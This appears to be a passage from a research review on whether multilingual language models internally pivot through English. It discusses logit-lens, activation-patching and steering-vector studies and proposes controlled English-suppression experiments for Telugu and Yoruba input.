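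The pooled results provide almost no evidence about Marathi or Urdu. Each language makes up 1 in 26 of the non-English prompts in the largest set. Even if a model pivoted to English on every Marathi prompt and on no others, the overall pivot rate would be under 4%. Adding these languages changed the results only modestly, which is therefore compatible with almost any behaviour in Marathi.

Icelandic is the most useful case. According to Shani and Basirat, neither mGPT nor BLOOM was trained on Icelandic or Czech. In BLOOM's middle layers, the probe assigned 84% of Icelandic words to Icelandic, 7% to Czech and 1% to English. It assigned 51% of Czech words to Czech and 37% to Icelandic. It assigned words from the seven languages in the training data to Icelandic or Czech less than 4% of the time.

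BLOOM therefore seems to keep the two unseen languages apart from those it was trained on, as the fourth position (no shared stage) would predict. But the separation could come from tokenization, because unfamiliar words usually split into more pieces and Shani and Basirat averaged the hidden states of each word's pieces. The pattern also didn't appear in mGPT, where the probe assigned about a third of the words in both languages to Hindi. Even in BLOOM, Icelandic and English could occupy separate regions and still share meaning in dimensions the probe ignores.

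The main risk for Marathi is that a probe will mistake it for Hindi. The 200-language classifier scored only about 0.75 on Hindi, the lowest score among the languages Llama 3.2 supports, because it confused Hindi with other languages written in Devanagari. Bayazit and colleagues have already run the Marathi prompts, so they could plot those results separately and count how often the Gaussian probe labels them Hindi at each layer. If the Hindi label is as common in the first layer as in the middle ones, it probably reflects the shared script, because almost no translation could have happened by the first layer.

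## Whether the decoded language affects the output

The English words that the logit lens decodes from the middle layers may be a step in the model's computation or only a by-product of it. To find out which, researchers have to alter a hidden state and see what happens to the answer.

### Changing the concept and the output language separately

Dumas and colleagues did this with activation patching in the smallest Llama 2. In their main example, one prompt asks for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and another asks for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They copied the hidden state at the end of the German prompt into the same position and layer of the French one, then let the model finish. They repeated this at every layer for 200 pairs of prompts:

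| Layer of the copied state | Typical answer | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "柠檬" (Chinese for lemon) | Nothing |
| 12–16 | "limone" (Italian for lemon) | The output language |
| 17–31 | "libro" (Italian for book) | The output language and the concept |

The output language therefore reaches the last position a few layers before the concept does. Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 1.5 produced "limone" less often, so the language and the concept probably arrive closer together in those models.

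To change only the concept, the researchers instead copied the state at the last token of the word to be translated. They replaced the state at the end of the French word for "lemon" with the one from the German word for "book", at a chosen layer and every later one. The model then output the Chinese word for "book" if the replacement began by about layer 15. After that layer, information about the original word had already reached the last position in the prompt.

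### Averaging a concept over several languages

These results would be possible if Llama 2 had a separate version of each concept for each input language, and had learned a separate translation step for each pair of languages. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for the same concept in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. If each state is the sum of a shared concept z_C and a language part z_i, the average over k languages is:

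(1/k) · Σ (z_C + z_i) = z_C + (1/k) · Σ z_i

Averaging the model's states across five languages blurs the language-specific parts but leaves the concept intact. The averaged state gave the correct Chinese word a higher probability than a state from German alone. This would be surprising if each language had its own version of the concept, because the average would then be a mixture that no translation step had learned to handle. Averaging over five sets of examples in a single language pair did not produce this gain. The researchers suggest that averaging across languages helps because the model may misread a word in one language but rarely in all five. They found the same improvement in five other models, including Aya-23 and the largest Llama 2.

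This counts against a literal English pivot, in which the model replaces the German word with an English one and then translates that. The averaged state doesn't belong to a word in any one language, yet the later layers used it better than a state from a real word. From layer 17 onwards, where the lens tends to show English in this model, copying the last state is enough to produce "libro", so that state carries more than an English word and already specifies Italian.

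The argument isn't conclusive, though. If the model had converted all five words into "book" by the middle layers, averaging would preserve that English word and correct for an occasional wrong conversion. A model could also store the English word alongside an instruction to answer in Italian.

The two Russian words for blue would make a better test. Italian also has separate words for light blue ("azzurro") and dark blue ("blu"). Researchers could copy the state for "голубой" (light blue) into a prompt that asks for an Italian word. If the model answered "azzurro", the state would have kept a distinction that the English word "blue" doesn't make. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that they used only very simple concepts, none of them specific to one language.

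The study tested Estonian only in a separate experiment, in which the model writes a definition of the concept in a copied state. For definitions in French, the copied state was an average of states from prompts in Korean, Japanese, Estonian and Finnish. The definitions were about as close to dictionary definitions as those the model wrote when it saw the word itself. But Estonian contributed only a quarter of each average, so the other languages could have supplied the right concept whenever the model misread the Estonian word. The study also reports the same trend for definitions that Gemma 2 wrote in Estonian, but that tests how the model writes Estonian. Neither version shows whether a model can get a usable concept from an Estonian word alone.

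### Steering with English vectors

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar argue instead that models select content words in a space close to English. They generated 720 sentences with each of four models and used the logit lens to look for an English equivalent of every word. GPT-4o judged the matches, and the researchers checked 100 of them by hand.

When Llama 3.1 wrote a French sentence about a boat, its middle layers decoded to "water", "lake" and "sun" before the French nouns, but no English equivalent came before "le" or "du". In Llama and Aya-23, English equivalents generally preceded nouns and verbs far more often than function words. For Mandarin output, the share of words with an English equivalent was 71% in Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya-23, the only one of the four whose developers list Chinese as a training language. The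 researchers looked only for English equivalents, so these shares don't measure how often Spanish or German ones also appeared.

The researchers then tested whether vectors derived from English could change what the models wrote. To make a vector for "animal", they took the average hidden state for sentences containing the word and subtracted the average for contrasting sentences. They added five times this vector, along with a vector for the desired output language, to the hidden states while the model continued an open-ended prompt. They counted the steering as successful if the sentence contained the target word and the model didn't repeat itself.

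Steering vectors made from English sentences worked best, even when the prompt and output were in another language. Schut and colleagues take this as evidence against a universal concept space, in which vectors from every language should work equally well. When Wu and colleagues steered sentiment in Spanish and Chinese, English vectors also worked better, though less consistently.

But vectors from different languages would work equally well only if researchers could estimate them equally well. Suppose that the model has a single language-neutral direction for "animal", of length 1, and that each estimated vector is this direction plus an unrelated error. If the error has length 0.3 for English and 0.67 for Dutch, the cosine similarity between the two vectors is:

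1 / √(1.09 × 1.45) ≈ 0.8

Suppose the English and Dutch vectors for a concept are about as similar to each other as the vectors that Schut and colleagues compared across languages. Suppose also that the English vector has a cosine of 0.96 with the concept's true direction, while the Dutch vector has a cosine of 0.83. The English vector would then steer the model better, even though the concept itself isn't English.

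English vectors could well be cleaner in practice. With Llama's tokenizer, the test words average 1.39 tokens in English and 1.80 to 2.12 in the other languages. English words also vary less in form. For example, "beautiful" corresponds to "schön", "schöne" and "schönen" in the German sentences. If token counts matter, Mandarin vectors should do much worse in Mixtral, where the Mandarin words average 3.52 tokens, than in Gemma 2, where they average 1.41.

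Part of the difference may be systematic rather than error, because Schut and colleagues could make vectors from two languages more alike by adding a vector for the language. They also blended the hidden states of questions about capital cities in two languages. The models' accuracy mostly stayed between their scores in those languages, but they tended to answer in English. This suggests that the models represent the fact in a way both languages share but are biased toward English output.

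The English vectors may work better because the model pivots through English or because they are estimated more cleanly. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could average the Dutch, French, German and Mandarin vectors, as Dumas and colleagues did with concepts. If the average worked as well as the English vector for output in a fifth language, cleaner estimation would be enough to explain the English advantage. Researchers could also compute a vector from each half of the sentences and match the languages on how well the two vectors agree. The case for a pivot would be stronger if the English vector still worked better after this matching.

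### When English, content and the final language take effect

In *Language Defaults Before Content* (November 2026), Qian and Scherrer tried to establish the order of these steps. They chose sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, then copied the model's state at the end of the successful prompt into the failing one, one layer at a time. As controls, they used the state for a different sentence and the average state over all sentences. If a control works as well as the matching state, the effect doesn't depend on the sentence's content.

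In a small Gemma 3 model, states from prompts that asked for English had little effect before layer 15. At layer 16, they switched many of the outputs to English. It made no difference whether the state came from the same sentence. One layer later, the matching state pulled ahead, so content had begun to transfer. States from prompts that asked for a non-English language mostly had no effect on the output language until layers 22 to 24. Even then, they switched only 8% of outputs from Ukrainian to Russian and 44% from Khmer to Chinese. The order was the same in two other models:

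| Model | Total layers | Switch to English | Content | Choice between closely related languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

At layer 16, copying in states from prompts that ended in a request for English switched the output to English, but states from prompts requesting Russian or Hindi had no comparable effect. This difference is better evidence that English is a default than the switch alone, which the copied request could explain. The Russian and Hindi requests might have failed because later layers used the original language name from earlier in the prompt instead. But that should have blocked the English request too, unless the model already favored English.

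Dumas and colleagues found that the output language arrives before the concept, whereas here most non-English languages arrive well after it. The choice of languages may explain the difference. Dumas and colleagues switched the output to Italian, which, like German, is well supported and written in Latin script, and Qian and Scherrer found that German behaves like English. Repeating the "libro" experiment with Hindi instead of Italian would show whether a less well-supported language also arrives before the concept.

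The logit lens points to similar layers. In the Nynorsk translations, the temporary rise in English function words began just after layer 16. In translations into Russian, the share of Cyrillic characters stayed at 0.10 or below until layer 23, then reached 0.38 at layer 24 and 0.97 at layer 33. The input was English in both cases, so the English words may have come from the input. Running the logit lens on the Kashmiri-to-Chinese prompts that Qian and Scherrer already use for patching would show whether they did.

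### Interventions with low-resource input

Some of this patching involved low-resource input. In seven comparisons, the successful and failing prompts asked for the same output language and differed only in the input language. Kashmiri or Khmer was the failing input for 996 of the 1,403 sentences. At layer 17, patching in a state from the same sentence in a better-supported language improved the translations by 1.79 points on chrF++, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation. Patching in a state from a different sentence lowered the score by 2.35 points.

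When the model translates from Kashmiri, its later layers can therefore use content that it read in Hindi. The results for Kashmiri aren't reported separately, and the gain is small, perhaps because the researchers changed only one vector. The experiment also doesn't test whether the model pivots through English, because it supplies better content without removing any English.

In *When Less Language is More*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) estimated the directions that distinguish 11 languages from one another, removed them from the middle layers and strengthened them again near the output. This moved the hidden states for non-English languages towards those for English, which barely changed. Average scores on school maths problems rose in all ten models they tested. For one Qwen model, accuracy rose from 16.8% to 20.0% in Swahili and from 36.8% to 37.2% in Telugu, where the gain was one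 problem out of the 250 tested in each language.

If making Swahili states more English-like helps, the middle layers may well work best on English-like input. But this change also removes differences between the languages, which would help if those layers worked on language-neutral concepts instead.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) report a re-test with Qwen2.5-7B in which the most accurate version often changed the language of the answer. It raised accuracy from 62.8% to 65.8%, but the share of answers that were both correct and in the requested language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%. The best version on this stricter measure gained only 1.6 points. They also note that the code released with the original study picks the best settings for each language separately, which would make small gains more likely to arise by chance. They don't know whether the published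 figures came from that version of the code.

Other experiments add information derived from English while the model is running. *Can you map it to English?* (2025) takes hidden states from English questions and inserts them into runs where the model fails in another language. It compares the result with a control that could supply the answer symbol but not the meaning. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) steers Gemma 2 with features derived from English and reports better maths scores in other languages. These experiments can show that information from English helps when the model would otherwise fail, but they can't show that the model depends on it when it succeeds.

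*LangFIR* (2026) removed English features from Llama 3.1. For most languages, removing a language's features made the model worse only at predicting text in that language. Removing the English features had almost no effect at most layers. Since the model needs English to predict English text, the edit must have missed most of what it uses for English, perhaps because, as the paper suggests, English is entangled with general concepts. The result is therefore not evidence that the model can do without English in its middle layers.

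Qian and Scherrer had a similar problem. When they turned a few hand-checked language features on or off, at most 5% of outputs were in English, while copying whole states changed the language of 76% to 97% of outputs in the same comparisons.

### Suppressing English during Telugu or Yoruba input

None of these experiments suppresses English while a model reads a low-resource language and then measures how much performance drops compared with a matched control. Llama 3.1 would suit this test because it often gets the right meaning from Telugu words. Researchers could have it translate Telugu words into Spanish, using worked examples and no English instructions. The output shouldn't be English, because suppressing English would directly damage an English answer. They would keep only the words that the unaltered model translates correctly.

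For the Telugu word for "flower", let û be a vector of length 1 in the direction the lens uses to score the English token "flower". (This is the token's row of the unembedding matrix, adjusted for the weights in the final normalisation.) The edit removes everything in the hidden state that lies along this direction:

h′ = h − (h · û) û

The lens then gives "flower" a score of zero. Researchers would have to repeat the edit in every middle layer and at every position from the Telugu word onwards, because later layers might otherwise restore the English component.

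The matched control subtracts a vector of the same length along the direction for "Blume", the German word for the same concept. German is well supported but is neither the input nor the output language. Another control uses an unrelated English word, such as "spoon", to measure the general damage from altering hidden states.

Suppose that the model starts with 200 correct words. It still gets 190 right after the "spoon" edit, 170 after the German edit and 110 after the English one. General damage then accounts for 10 of the 90 words lost to the English edit. Another 20 are what the model loses when the edit removes the same concept in a different language. The remaining 60 are the loss specific to English. Other results would point to other explanations:

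| Result with Telugu input | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The English edit costs far more than the German one | Later layers use an English-like component |
| Both cost about the same, and more than the unrelated word | Later layers use the concept, whatever its language |
| Each costs little alone, but removing several languages together costs a lot | Later layers can draw on a mixture of languages |
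| No edit costs more than the unrelated word | The decoded words are a by-product, or the edit missed what the model uses |

To rule out a failed edit in the last case, researchers could first try the edit on translation from Spanish into English, where removing the English answer should clearly reduce performance. They should also run the whole test with French input. If removing the English answer reduced performance as much for French as for Telugu, the model would depend on English to a similar degree in both. A much smaller drop for Telugu would suggest that the model gets from Telugu to the Spanish answer in some way other than through English.

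For whole sentences, researchers would need a broader English direction, such as the average difference between English and other text. Removing a language this way is hard. After Punglia and colleagues removed ten language directions, a newly trained classifier could still identify the language from the remaining hidden state more than 99% of the time. Removing ten random directions didn't affect the original classifier, but removing the ten directions with the most variance, chosen without language labels, often hurt it about as much as removing the language directions did. Random directions are therefore too easy a control, and a control for English should account for as much of the hidden states' variance as the English direction does.

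Yoruba is harder to test because a model that already understands it poorly has little ability to lose. If a model scores 30% on questions with four choices, where guessing gives 25%, losing all understanding would lower its score by only five points. Researchers would have to find a model that reads Yoruba well despite being trained on little Yoruba text, or select enough Yoruba words that the model translates reliably. They could also start with Khmer, for which Qian and Scherrer have already collected sentences and reading questions that can be used to test several models.
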